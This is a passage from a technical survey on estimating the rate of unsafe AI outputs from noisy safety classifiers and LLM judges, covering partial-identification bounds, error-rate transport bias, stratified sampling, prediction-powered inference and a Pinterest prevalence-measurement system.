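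| Claude-2 | 27.2% | 34.5% | 86.3% | 15.6% to 78.9% |

The combined range is 49.7% to 70.7%, and both ends come from GPT-4. This range uses the measured accuracy as the floor. Using lower confidence limits for all six rates instead widens it to 46.8–74.4%. Even the wider range is slightly too favourable, because the floors and the flag rates come from the same responses.

Keeping only the average number of votes bounds the unsafe rate between 34.8% and 73.1%, a range almost twice as wide as the one with named models. For another 28,194 responses, only the vote counts were available, and the range was 55.4% to 100%.

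The full linear programme gave the same range as the three separate flag rates, unlike in the invented system. Toxic responses were so common here that every response GPT-4 flagged could have been toxic without violating the other models' floors.

The models clearly shared errors. All three missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses and wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of the others, whereas independent errors would give 4.5% and 0.3%. Applying the three-detector formula to the published flag patterns gives a toxic share of 51%, which is 14 percentage points too low, and a sensitivity of 97% for GPT-4. All of the formula's estimates are possible values, so the auditor would see no sign of a problem in the fit.

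### Capping the dependence

Ameur and colleagues propose an option between assuming independence and allowing any dependence. Their three-judge formula uses four numbers from the votes, the three covariances and the third central moment T. The auditor sets a cap, Γ, on how far each number may lie from the value that independence implies. The range then contains every θ for which some set of J's satisfies

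|M − F(θ, J)| ≤ Γ

where M stands for the four observed numbers and F for the values under independence. With a cap of zero, this is the original formula.

In the simulated example, the true unsafe rate is 0.525, and the formula that assumes independence gives 0.502. A cap based on the simulation's known dependence gives a range of 0.413 to 0.597, and half that cap gives 0.457 to 0.547. Both ranges contain the true rate, but a real auditor would not know the dependence and so could not set the cap this way.

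The auditor can't get the cap from the votes either, because they don't show how much of the agreement comes from shared errors. In the invented traffic where A and B share false alarms, an auditor might assume that C is independent and that shared false alarms raise the covariance of A and B by at most 0.010. If the auditor lets T change to match, the range for the unsafe rate is 1.9% to 3.3%, which contains the true rate of 2%. A cap of 0.005 gives a range of 2.6% to 3.3%, which excludes the true rate, even though both caps fit the flags equally well.

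Ameur and colleagues therefore require the cap on dependence to come from human labels, tests on deliberately altered outputs or a range fixed in advance. An auditor with none of these should report the estimate that assumes independence, along with a curve showing how the range of possible unsafe rates widens as the cap rises, and should not use that estimate to rank systems. The range of unsafe rates can also be wider than necessary, because it is calculated from four summary numbers instead of the full pattern of flags.

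### Whether the ranges are too wide to act on

The obvious objection to reporting bounds is that a decision-maker wants a single number. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers, but by 1977 he considered them too wide to be useful. For example, *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) could only place the share of people in Illinois infected by 6 April 2020 between 0.1% and 51.7%. Most of that width came from the 99.5% of people who had not been tested.

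Low prevalence makes the problem worse. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (Toulis, 2020) treated the error rates of antibody tests as unknown and found an informative range for prevalence in New York State, 13% to 17%. For California, the range was 0% to 2%, so the data could not show whether the virus was almost absent or had infected one person in fifty. Safety audits usually resemble the California case because unsafe outputs are rare.

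Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that researchers should accept a wide range when the data and well-supported assumptions lead to one. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range, but fewer people have reason to believe them. In the toxicity data, assuming independence would have given a precise estimate that was off by 14 points.

A wide range can still be enough to answer a question. Manski and Molinari's upper bound on Italy's fatality rate among infected people was 8.6%, below the 12.5% among confirmed cases. If the invented system's unsafe rate is between 0.9% and 2.4%, it meets a limit of 3% and exceeds a limit of 0.5%. The auditor needs better evidence only if the limit falls inside the range. That evidence could come from more labels, since more unlabelled traffic would not help. With 10,000 known-safe outputs, the auditor could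 put upper and lower bounds on each false alarm rate, much as Shen and colleagues restrict a judge's error rates to ranges. Even without the overlaps, this would narrow the range from 0.9–4.0% to about 1.4–2.6%, with the same lower bounds on sensitivity.

Manski describes rules for choosing with only a range when the decision can't wait. Suppose a second filter would remove every unsafe output from the invented system, but would block so many harmless ones that its operator considers the filter as harmful as a 2% unsafe rate. Under the maximin rule, the operator compares worst cases. The worst case is 2.4% without the filter and the equivalent of 2% with it, so the operator installs it. Under the minimax-regret rule, the operator compares the most harm each option could do beyond that of the best choice. This is 0.4 points for leaving the filter off and 1.1 points for installing it, so the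 operator leaves it off. Filtering about 27% of the traffic would reduce the largest possible regret to 0.3 points. The rules disagree because they treat risk differently, but the operator can apply either without knowing the rate.

A more serious weakness is that the floors can be wrong. In the earlier example, 1% of outputs are harmful financial advice that no detector recognises. The flag patterns don't change, so the linear programme still gives bounds of 0.9% to 2.4%, although the true rate is 3%. Detector A's sensitivity across all unsafe outputs is 61%, far below its floor of 85%, but an auditor who measured that floor on a benchmark without financial advice would not know this.

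## When error rates measured on one set of outputs do not hold for another

In the financial-advice example, the floor on detector A's sensitivity was wrong because it came from a different set of outputs. Applying error rates from one set of outputs to another is called transport. The Rogan-Gladen correction and the floors used to compute the bounds both depend on transport, and so does the partially-latent class model when its known-safe outputs come from outside the traffic.

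### Why a detector's error rates change

Sensitivity and specificity are averages over many kinds of output, so both can change when the mix changes, even if the detector and the unsafe rate stay the same.

A detector's error rate can differ greatly between languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested safety classifiers on hateful statements that contain no slurs or insults. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B missed 8.6% of them in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin script. Its developers built it to assess requests to a language model, not to moderate hate speech, so these figures may not apply to its normal use.

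The choice of safe outputs also matters. The same classifier flagged 20% to 31% of harmless statements, depending on the language, because the statements were written to resemble hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful remark in order to reject it. An auditor who applied such a false alarm rate to ordinary traffic would probably estimate a negative unsafe rate. Using simple safe outputs, such as recipes, makes the false alarm rate too low and the estimated unsafe rate too high.

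Long texts are harder for most classifiers. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short safe and unsafe passages inside neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 classifier configurations. As total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the average share of unsafe passages detected fell from 73% to 23%, while average specificity rose slightly, from 87% to 88%. The main cause was dilution, since detection fell much less when copies of the unsafe passage filled the whole text. Length can also affect false alarms. In *TRACE*, Wu and colleagues found that most false alarms on one dataset came from the longest fifth of the safe responses.

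Classifiers' results also vary with the kind of harm. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crimes than about chemical weapons and explosives. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of safety judges varied with the harm category and with the model that wrote the response.

A detector's error rate can vary widely with the model being audited. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three language-model judges assess software patches from 35 coding agents, using automated tests as the reference. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of the patches that failed the tests, depending on the agent. All three judges tended to accept failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them, even for the same software problem. A safety audit would have the same difficulty if a newer model's unsafe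 outputs were harder to recognise.

Some of these differences come from agent behaviors that an auditor might not think to measure. Li also tested judges on customer-service conversations by two agents, one based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on GPT-4o. In the retail tasks, the GPT-4o agent succeeded 9.0 percentage points less often than the Claude agent, but GPT-6 Sol rated it successful 17.8 points more often. The Claude agent often called a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn. The written policy discouraged this, but the reference labels did not account for it. GPT-6 Sol cited this rule in almost a third of its rejections of successful Claude conversations and in none of its rejections of successful GPT-4o conversations.

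### How much bias transport causes

Write t for specificity, so that t = 1 − f. Let s₀ and t₀ be the sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set, and s* and t* their values in the traffic. The flag rate in the traffic is

μ = θs* + (1 − θ)(1 − t*)

The auditor corrects it with the calibration values and obtains

(μ + t₀ − 1) / J₀, where J₀ = s₀ + t₀ − 1

To find the bias, substitute the first equation into the second and subtract the true rate, written as θJ₀/J₀. The result is the formula that Ameur and colleagues give:

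bias = [θ(s* − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t*)] / J₀

Suppose the invented detector A flags 2% of ordinary safe text and 12% of harmless crime fiction. If crime fiction makes up 10% of the safe outputs in the calibration set but 20% of the safe traffic, A's specificity is 0.97 in calibration and 0.96 in traffic. With sensitivity unchanged, the auditor overestimates the unsafe rate by 0.98 × 0.01 / 0.87, or 1.1 percentage points, getting 3.1% instead of 2%. Sensitivity would have to fall from 0.90 to 0.41 to cause an underestimate of the same size.

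The same change in specificity would distort the estimate far more if only 47 outputs in 100,000 were unsafe. The estimate would be 1.2%, about 25 times the true rate.

Applying error rates measured on one set of outputs to another can also reverse a comparison. For example, a new version of the model might lower the true unsafe rate from 2% to 1.5% but write more crime fiction, which reduces A's specificity to 0.96. Using the old error rates, the auditor would estimate an unsafe rate of 2.6% for the new version and conclude that it is less safe than the old one.

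Ameur and colleagues tested the correction on a partly synthetic benchmark with four agents. They gave it the exact average error rates of the calibration set, so the only source of bias was applying those rates to other outputs. The largest bias was 24.5 percentage points. On average, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and the correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs.

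### Measurements on real judges

Most of the evidence on whether error rates hold from one set of outputs to another concerns judges of task success or correct answers, not safety. Sensitivity here means the probability that a judge accepts a successful attempt.

In AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' task records with expert labels, three judges had sensitivities of 0.84, 0.88 and 0.88 on the shortest third of the records. Their sensitivities were 0.18, 0.36 and 0.48 on the third containing the long or capped records. Ameur and colleagues report these numbers from an earlier analysis of the public data, which they do not name and did not rerun. They do not claim that length itself caused the fall, since long tasks may differ in other ways. In the same analysis, using error rates measured on the other agents to estimate an agent's success rate gave results between 18.6 points too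 low and 9.7 points too high.

Li analysed the same benchmark separately and found that one GPT-4o judge accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed attempts, depending on the agent. Correcting one agent's score with another's error rates increased the average error in comparisons between agents from 4.3 to 6.7 points. In simulations where the error rates were the same for every agent, the correction usually reduced the error.

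The damage was greater for the coding agents. Li measured each judge's error rates on an older agent version and used them to correct the success rate of a newer one. The correction made the comparison less accurate in 59 of 60 cases and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges' J was low, with medians of 0.19 to 0.38, and the correction divides by J, so it magnified both the change in error rates and the sampling noise. Noise alone does not explain the result, because in simulations with stable error rates the correction multiplied the error by 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

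*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when two models share one calibration set. Two judges assessed the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions. In biology, Gemma's answers were correct 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen's. But when the judges' error rates were measured only on Qwen's answers, the corrected scores put Gemma behind Qwen by 33.0 points with one judge and 21.8 with the other, and neither 95% interval included zero.

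The bias formula accounts for most of this error. The first judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and it rejected 39.5% of Qwen's wrong answers and 34.8% of Gemma's. With these rates, the formula gives an estimate of Gemma's accuracy that is 46 points too low; the actual estimate was 52 points too low. Calibrating the judge on each model separately moved the estimated difference close to zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones.

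Fiedler recommends comparing a judge's J on the two models before sharing calibration, but warns that a small difference does not prove sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero. With one judge, shared calibration still made Gemma appear 8.9 points less accurate than the other model, although their true accuracies differed by 0.3 points.

J is an especially weak check when unsafe outputs are rare. If detector A's specificity fell by one point and its sensitivity rose by one point, J would not change, but the estimated unsafe rate would be 1.1 points too high. The auditor should therefore compare specificities directly.

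Li points out that repeatedly testing a detector on the same labelled outputs can reveal a change in the detector, but not a change in the outputs it has to assess.

### Estimating error rates within groups

If the auditor knows which features affect the error rates, one remedy is to divide the outputs into groups, or strata, by those features. The auditor corrects the flag rate in each group with that group's own error rates, then averages the results according to each group's share of the traffic:

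θ = Σₓ p(x) × [μ(x) + t(x) − 1] / J(x)

Here x is the group and p(x) is its share. In the earlier example, suppose crime fiction makes up 20% of the traffic, 2% of each group is unsafe, and A catches 90% of the unsafe outputs in both groups. A then flags 13.56% of the crime fiction and 3.76% of the other text. The corrected rates, (0.1356 − 0.12)/0.78 and (0.0376 − 0.02)/0.88, both equal 2%, so the bias disappears.

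Ameur and colleagues prove that this method identifies the true rate under the following conditions:

- Within a group, the chance of a flag depends only on whether the output is unsafe. It must not also depend on which model wrote the output or whether the output is from the calibration set or the traffic.
- The calibration set includes both safe and unsafe outputs from every group that occurs in the traffic.
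- The detector's J is not zero in any of these groups.

The first condition can fail, as in the customer-service conversations. Grouping them by length and task would not have corrected for the Claude agent's tendency to call a tool and reply in the same turn.

When a group has no labels, the data are consistent with any unsafe rate from 0% to 100% in that group. Suppose 5% of the invented traffic is in a language that the calibration set lacks, and 2% of the rest is unsafe. The rest contributes 1.9 percentage points to the overall rate and the unlabelled language contributes between 0 and 5, so the overall rate is between 1.9% and 6.9%. If the auditor has good evidence that at most 10% of outputs in that language are unsafe, the range narrows to 1.9–2.4%. The auditor could get a single number by assuming that the other groups' error rates apply there, but it may be wrong. In an example by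 Ameur and colleagues, extrapolating in this way from short task records gave 43.1%. The true rate was 52.5%, and the range without extrapolation was 44.5% to 64.5%.

Dividing outputs by several features soon requires many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 groups, combining four lengths, four task types and three levels of tool use. They counted a group as adequately labelled if it had at least five labels from each true class.

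| Calibration labels | Traffic in adequately labelled groups | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 21% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42% | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 | 64% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 80% | 7.7 points |

For groups with too few labels, the estimate used the overall error rates. Labelling a random sample of the traffic itself gave a much more accurate estimate in this simulation.

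A safety audit would usually need even more labels. Five unsafe outputs in each of 48 groups is 240 in total. If 2% of outputs are unsafe, a random sample would need about 12,000 outputs to contain that many, and some groups would still have fewer than five.

Small groups also make error rates look more different than they are. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a classifier with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 test cases per language, the best and worst observed rates differed by 9.2 percentage points on average, and with 800 cases by 3.3. An auditor who splits the data wherever the observed rates differ will often be correcting for differences that are due to chance.

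When unsafe outputs are rare, the auditor can label fewer outputs by estimating specificity for each group and using one sensitivity for all of them, because safe outputs are easier to collect and errors in specificity affect the estimate more. In the crime-fiction example, suppose A caught only 60% of the unsafe crime fiction. Assuming a sensitivity of 90% in both groups would still give an estimate of 1.8%, much closer to the true 2% than the 3.1% from using a single specificity.

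Modelling the error rates as functions of the features (covariates) also reduces the number of labels needed. Separate rates for 48 groups require 96 numbers for one detector. A logistic regression in which length, task type and tool use have separate additive effects needs only 18, nine each for sensitivity and specificity. It can also predict error rates for combinations that nobody has labelled, but those predictions depend on the effects being additive. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a related idea to judges that compare responses. Its method uses earlier models to estimate how a judge's bias depends on features of the response, then adjusts for that bias when scoring a new model.

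### Latent class regression and what must stay constant

These methods need labels to measure the error rates. Latent class regression instead adds covariates to a latent class model, so it can estimate how both the unsafe rate and the error rates vary from unlabelled flags. For two classes and yes-or-no detectors, the version that Ouyang and Xu (2021), in *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates*, study has two equations:

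log[θ(x) / (1 − θ(x))] = β₀ + β₁x

log[P(j flags) / (1 − P(j flags))] = γ_jc + λ_j z

In the first equation, the unsafe rate can depend on a feature x, such as topic. In the second, detector j's flags can depend on the true class c and on a feature z, such as length or language. Each equation can include several features, and the same feature can appear in both. The detectors must be independent of one another within each combination of true class and z.

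The coefficient λ_j is the same for both classes, so a feature must change the log-odds of a flag by the same amount for safe and unsafe outputs. In effect, a feature can make the detector more likely to flag any output, much as a lower threshold would, but cannot make it worse at telling safe from unsafe. The odds of a flag on an unsafe output, divided by the odds on a safe one, must therefore be the same in every group.

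Real classifiers can violate this restriction badly. The results of Sabadin and colleagues imply that Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's odds of flagging the hateful statements were about 30 times its odds of flagging the harmless ones in English, but only 1.4 times in Arabic. The length results are also hard to reconcile with the restriction, because sensitivity fell sharply while specificity hardly changed.

An analyst could give each class its own coefficients, but this adds unknowns. Ouyang and Xu show that even for the restricted model, conditions published in 2004 are necessary but not sufficient for identification, and they derive stronger conditions that are sufficient.

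With three detectors and plenty of traffic, the auditor can avoid these restrictions by applying the three-detector formula separately in each group, as Ameur and colleagues propose. The methods differ in what they require to stay constant:

| Method | What must be the same in every group | What may differ between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Hui and Walter's method, with two detectors and two groups | Each detector's sensitivity and specificity | The unsafe rate, which must differ |
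| Latent class regression | Each feature's effect on the log-odds of a flag, for both true classes | The unsafe rate and how readily each detector flags |
| Three-detector formula in each group | Nothing | The unsafe rate and all error rates |

Separating outputs into groups can also reduce the dependence between detectors, such as shared misses in a language they all handle badly. But it removes only the dependence explained by the features used to form the groups. In an analysis of AgentRewardBench, judges were still substantially dependent after the records were grouped by length and true outcome.

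## Choosing which outputs to label, and estimates that need no error model

An auditor can avoid the problems of dependence and transport by having people label a random sample of the traffic itself, in which every output has a known chance of selection. If the labels are correct, the estimate is right on average whatever errors the detectors make. The detectors are used only to make it more precise.

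In the invented system, 2,000 outputs drawn at random for labeling would include about 40 unsafe ones. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/2,000), or 0.31 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 2.6%. The auditor can halve the standard error with the same number of labels by using a detector to choose which outputs to label.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged outputs separately

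Suppose reviewers label 1,000 random outputs from those that detector A flags and 1,000 from the rest. A flags 4.74% of the traffic, and 38% of these outputs are unsafe. Of the remaining 95.26%, only 0.21% are unsafe. Reviewers would therefore find about 380 unsafe outputs in one sample and 2 in the other. Weighting each result by its group's share of the traffic gives

0.0474 × 380/1,000 + 0.9526 × 2/1,000 = 0.0199

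The standard error is

√(0.0474² × 0.38 × 0.62/1,000 + 0.9526² × 0.0021 × 0.9979/1,000) = 0.0016

or 0.16 percentage points. A purely random sample would need about 8,000 labels to match it.

The unflagged group accounts for 78% of the remaining variance. Because the group is so large, each unsafe output found there raises the estimate by almost 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.005 for one in the flagged group. There is also a 12% chance that the 1,000 unflagged labels contain no unsafe outputs. The estimate would then be 1.8%, and the usual formula would give a 95% interval of 1.7% to 1.9%, which excludes the true rate. Exact binomial limits avoid this mistake because they allow for up to 0.3% of the unflagged outputs being unsafe even when none are found in 1,000 labels.

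Labelling only flagged outputs can't reveal these misses. It would give a precise estimate of the share of traffic that is both flagged and unsafe, 1.8%, but would not measure how many of the other outputs are unsafe. In the earlier financial-advice example, the unflagged sample would contain about 12 unsafe outputs instead of 2, and the estimate would rise to the true 3%.

### The weighted estimator

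Statisticians have a general version of this method, the augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator. Ameur and colleagues recommend it as the default whenever human labels are affordable. For N outputs, it is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ gᵢ + (Lᵢ/pᵢ)(Yᵢ − gᵢ) ]

where

- gᵢ is a guess at the probability that output i is unsafe, based on the detectors or anything else known about every output;
- pᵢ is the probability of selecting the output for labelling;
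- Lᵢ is 1 if reviewers labelled it and 0 otherwise;
- Yᵢ is its true status, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe.

The average of the guesses alone would be an ordinary detector-based estimate, and the rest of the formula corrects its bias. For each labelled output, it multiplies the error in the guess by 1/pᵢ, because the output represents others that nobody labelled. If the two samples of 1,000 came from a million outputs, p would be 1 in 47 for flagged outputs and 1 in 953 for the others, so an unsafe output in the unflagged sample would represent 953 outputs.

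Over repeated random draws, Lᵢ/pᵢ averages 1. Output i therefore contributes gᵢ + (Yᵢ − gᵢ) = Yᵢ on average, and the guess cancels however inaccurate it is. This requires that the auditor knows every pᵢ, that no pᵢ is zero, and that no output's guess uses that output's own label. An auditor who fits the guesses to the labels can meet the last condition by cross-fitting, which means dividing the outputs into parts and making the guesses for each part from the labels in the others.

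Bad guesses still make the estimate less precise. With 2,000 random labels and guesses of 38% for flagged outputs and 0.2% for unflagged ones, the standard error is 0.26 percentage points. If the auditor swapped the two guesses, the estimate would still average 2%, but its standard error would be 0.44 points, larger than if the auditor had ignored the detector.

Ameur and colleagues tested this estimator on the four-agent benchmark where estimates corrected with transported error rates were off by up to 24.5 points. The estimator's largest bias was below 0.3 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time.

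### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers often use a special case called prediction-powered inference (PPI). Its basic version uses the detector's verdict as the guess, 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. If every output is equally likely to be selected for labeling, the estimate is the flag rate in the traffic minus the amount by which the flag rate exceeds the true unsafe rate in the labeled sample.

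A value of 1 is a poor guess for an output that detector A flags, because 62% of its flags are false alarms. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies each flag by a number λ, chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. With plentiful traffic, the best λ for A is 0.38, which is the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe minus the share of unflagged outputs that are unsafe.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these estimators with methods that model the judge's errors. It proves that for yes-or-no labels, maximum likelihood and PPI++ with the best λ have the same variance in large samples. No method can have a lower variance without further assumptions. Basic PPI has a higher variance, and the Rogan-Gladen correction has the highest. The next table applies the paper's formulas to the invented system, with 2,000 labels and unlimited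 unlabelled traffic, and adds the two methods from the start of this section.

| Estimate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random labels, Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.45 |
| Random labels, basic PPI | 0.39 |
| Random labels, ignoring the detector | 0.31 |
| Random labels, PPI++ or maximum likelihood | 0.26 |
| 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged labels | 0.16 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does badly because it uses the labels only to measure sensitivity and the false alarm rate, ignoring how many of the labelled outputs are unsafe. Maximum likelihood uses that information but does no better than PPI++. With one detector, the three unknowns (θ, s and f) can describe any relationship between yes-or-no labels and flags, so the error model adds no information. An error model can help only if it adds an assumption, such as a known range for f or independence between several detectors.

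Chen and colleagues found the same order on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. With about 40 to 50 labels, the average 90% interval was 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++ and maximum likelihood, 35 to 44 for basic PPI, and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. The rates being estimated were close to 50%. When unsafe outputs are rare, basic PPI can be worse than using no detector, as the table shows.

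The sampling design can provide most of the benefit of these corrections. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, divided items into ten bins by a judge's score and labelled the same proportion of each bin. Even the best possible linear correction then reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%. Without the bins, corrections reduced it by up to 38% on the human-preference data. In the invented system, sampling the flagged and unflagged groups in proportion to their size also gives a standard error of 0.26 points without any correction, the same as PPI++. Labelling a much larger share of the flagged group reduces it further, to 0.16.

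### How to divide the labels

To minimize the variance of the estimate, the number of labels in each group should be proportional to the group's share of the traffic times σ, the standard deviation of the true labels within it. If a share q of the group is unsafe, σ is √(q(1 − q)). This rule, called Neyman allocation, puts 691 of the 2,000 labels in A's flagged group and 1,309 in the unflagged group, for a standard error of 0.15 points. An equal split has only 10% more variance, so a rough idea of q is enough to choose the split. Labelling the same proportion of each group gives three times the variance of the best allocation.

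Uneven allocation helps much less when unsafe outputs are common. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, labelling every task record with the same probability gave an estimate with only 7.7% more variance than the best rule did. Using a rule learned from a pilot sample gained almost nothing with 20,000 records, but with 500,000 the variance was only 1.8% above the best rule's.

A bigger problem is that the auditor doesn't know σ in advance and may have to infer it from the detectors. Liu and colleagues tried this on 19 question-answering systems, using an automatic judge's scores to predict where human labels would vary. The effect on mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge's scores implied that nearly all the answers in its highest-scoring bin were supported by their sources, when only 77% were, so the rule cut the labels there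 from 25 to 5. A safety detector that rates harms it can't recognise as almost certainly safe would divert reviewers from them in the same way.

Ameur and colleagues therefore set a lower limit on every selection probability:

p = min{1, max{p_min, cσ}}

The constant c makes the expected number of labels match the budget. The limit p_min guarantees some labels even where the detectors find nothing wrong.

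This protection matters most when the detectors look excellent. Suppose the auditor divides the invented traffic by all eight flag patterns of A, B and C. Of every 100,000 outputs, 92,239 get no flags, and only 12 of those are unsafe. Neyman allocation would assign 883 of the 2,000 labels to this unflagged group, and the formula would give a standard error of just 0.05 points. But those 883 labels would usually include no unsafe outputs, and finding none is compatible with up to 0.3% of all traffic being both unsafe and unflagged. The auditor could trust the 0.05-point standard error only if they already knew how rare the misses were.

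At OpenAI's estimated harassment rate of 47 in 100,000, even good sampling leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 1,000 labels in each of A's two groups, the standard error would be 0.024 percentage points, about half the rate. For a precise estimate, an auditor would need many more labels than people can usually provide, which is one reason to let language models do the labelling.

### A daily measurement system at Pinterest

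*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system measures the share of views that go to posts violating a policy, so a post with a million views counts a million times. If each output of an AI system were viewed once, this share would equal the unsafe rate.

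Each day, the system gives every post that anyone viewed a weight,

w = views × (score^γ + ε)

where the score comes from Pinterest's existing safety classifiers. It then draws a random sample, with each post's chance of selection p proportional to w. The small constant ε keeps every post eligible, and a post without a score gets a substitute such as that day's median. A language model labels the sampled posts using instructions that policy experts have reviewed. The estimate is

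θ̂ = Σ (views × label / p) / Σ (views / p)

with both sums over the sampled posts. Statisticians call this the Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator. It is close to the weighted estimator with every guess set to zero, since the classifier scores affect only which posts the system selects. A post with twice the chance of selection counts half as much per view.

In three policy areas, using the scores multiplied the share of violating posts in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. Samples typically contain 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each area. Pinterest keeps its violation rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues use simulations to show how much precision the method gains. In a simulated population where 0.5% of posts violated the policy, changing γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46% with 10,000 labels.

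Raising γ too far widens the interval. At a γ of 4, 20% of the sample violated the policy, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at a γ of 1. Posts with low scores were so unlikely to be sampled that the few included had very large weights. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violating posts, and Pinterest uses 1.

In another simulation, the classifiers' scores became less informative over time. The interval grew 27% wider with moderate deterioration and 63% wider with severe deterioration, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. Random selection kept the bias low without anyone having to know how the scores had changed.

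The sampling method doesn't correct for wrong labels, so Pinterest still needs an error model for the labelling. If 0.1% of views went to violating posts, a labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce an estimate of 0.19%. People check a random subsample of each day's posts to measure these error rates on the content being labelled. The system normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the Rogan-Gladen correction if the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or if labelling errors could be mistaken for a real trend.

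### What modelling the detectors' errors can add

With a single detector, an error model is useful only if the auditor knows more about the detector's error rates than can be learned from the labels. Shen and colleagues derive how much this extra knowledge improves the estimate. With 2,000 random labels and a million unlabelled outputs from the invented system, the maximum likelihood estimate has a standard error of 0.26 percentage points. If the auditor also knew detector A's error rates exactly, the standard error would fall to 0.02 percentage points.

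The assumed rates would have to be very accurate. An error of 0.2 percentage points in A's false alarm rate would shift the estimate by about as much as the original standard error, and more traffic would not remove that bias. Estimating the false alarm rate from the 2,000 labels gives a standard error of 0.39 points, which is too large. A large set of known-safe outputs could give a precise enough estimate, but only if A raises false alarms on them as often as on safe traffic.

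Shen and colleagues limit the error rates to 75% credible ranges calculated from the labels. These ranges contain no outside information, which helps explain why the gain without stratification was only about 9%.

An error model is also a weak tool for showing that the unsafe rate is below a limit ℓ. The test in *Noisy but Valid* lowers the corresponding flag rate, μ_ℓ, to allow for chance and passes the model only if its flag rate is below

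μ_ℓ − 1.645 √[ μ_ℓ(1 − μ_ℓ)/n + ℓ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − ℓ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ ]

Here n is the number of outputs the detector scanned, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled unsafe and safe outputs. In large samples, a model whose unsafe rate equals the limit has a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose the limit is 3%, reviewers label 2,000 random outputs, and A scans a million. The limit corresponds to a flag rate of 5.61%, which the test lowers to about 4.95%. A flags 4.74% of the invented traffic, which is below that, but the system would pass only about 70% of the time because the estimated error rates vary from sample to sample. It would pass about 88% of the time if reviewers counted the unsafe outputs among the 2,000 they labeled and didn't use A. If they instead labeled 1,000 outputs that A flagged and 1,000 that it didn't, the system would nearly always pass.

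Tests based on PPI also usually outperformed this one in the paper's own experiments. Both performed worse than a test given the judge's exact error rates. The paper argues that its method has another use, because auditors can use the estimated error rates to choose a judge. It also warns that its normal approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

A panel of several detectors can replace labels if the detectors are conditionally independent. Ameur and colleagues used simulations to compare the three-judge formula, which uses no labels, with a random audit of 10% of the task records. When the judges had little dependence on each other, the formula's average error was 0.85 percentage points, about the same as the audit's. As dependence increased, the formula's error rose to 3.43 points, while the audit's stayed between 0.62 and 0.96.

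The contest favours labelling more than a real safety audit would. Precision depends on the number of labels rather than their share of the traffic, and labelling 10% of a million outputs would take 100,000 labels. Still, a small random sample can match a biased panel of detectors. In the invented traffic where A and B share false alarms, the three-detector formula is wrong by 1.3 percentage points. A random sample of about 110 labelled outputs has a standard error of that size, and more labels reduce it.

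### Checking the results repeatedly

Auditors often look at the results as labels arrive and stop once the interval seems decisive. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for only one look. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, recomputing the interval after each of up to 3,000 task records. Only 53.5% of the audits had intervals that all contained the true rate.

Their alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate with a probability of at least 95%, whenever the auditor stops. To see how it works, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against a candidate value of θ. For each output, the result of the bet depends on

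Wᵢ = gᵢ + (Lᵢ/pᵢ)(Yᵢ − gᵢ) − θ

If the candidate is the true rate, W averages zero, so the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The auditor therefore excludes a candidate once the gambler's money reaches that amount, and the remaining candidates form the interval.

The gambler multiplies the money by 1 + bWᵢ after each output, where b is a small number fixed in advance. In practice, the method averages over several values of b, with half of the money bet on θ being too low and half on θ being too high. To keep the money from becoming negative, b must be smaller than the lowest selection probability, p_min. A very low p_min therefore forces small bets, which can delay the exclusion of wrong values of θ.

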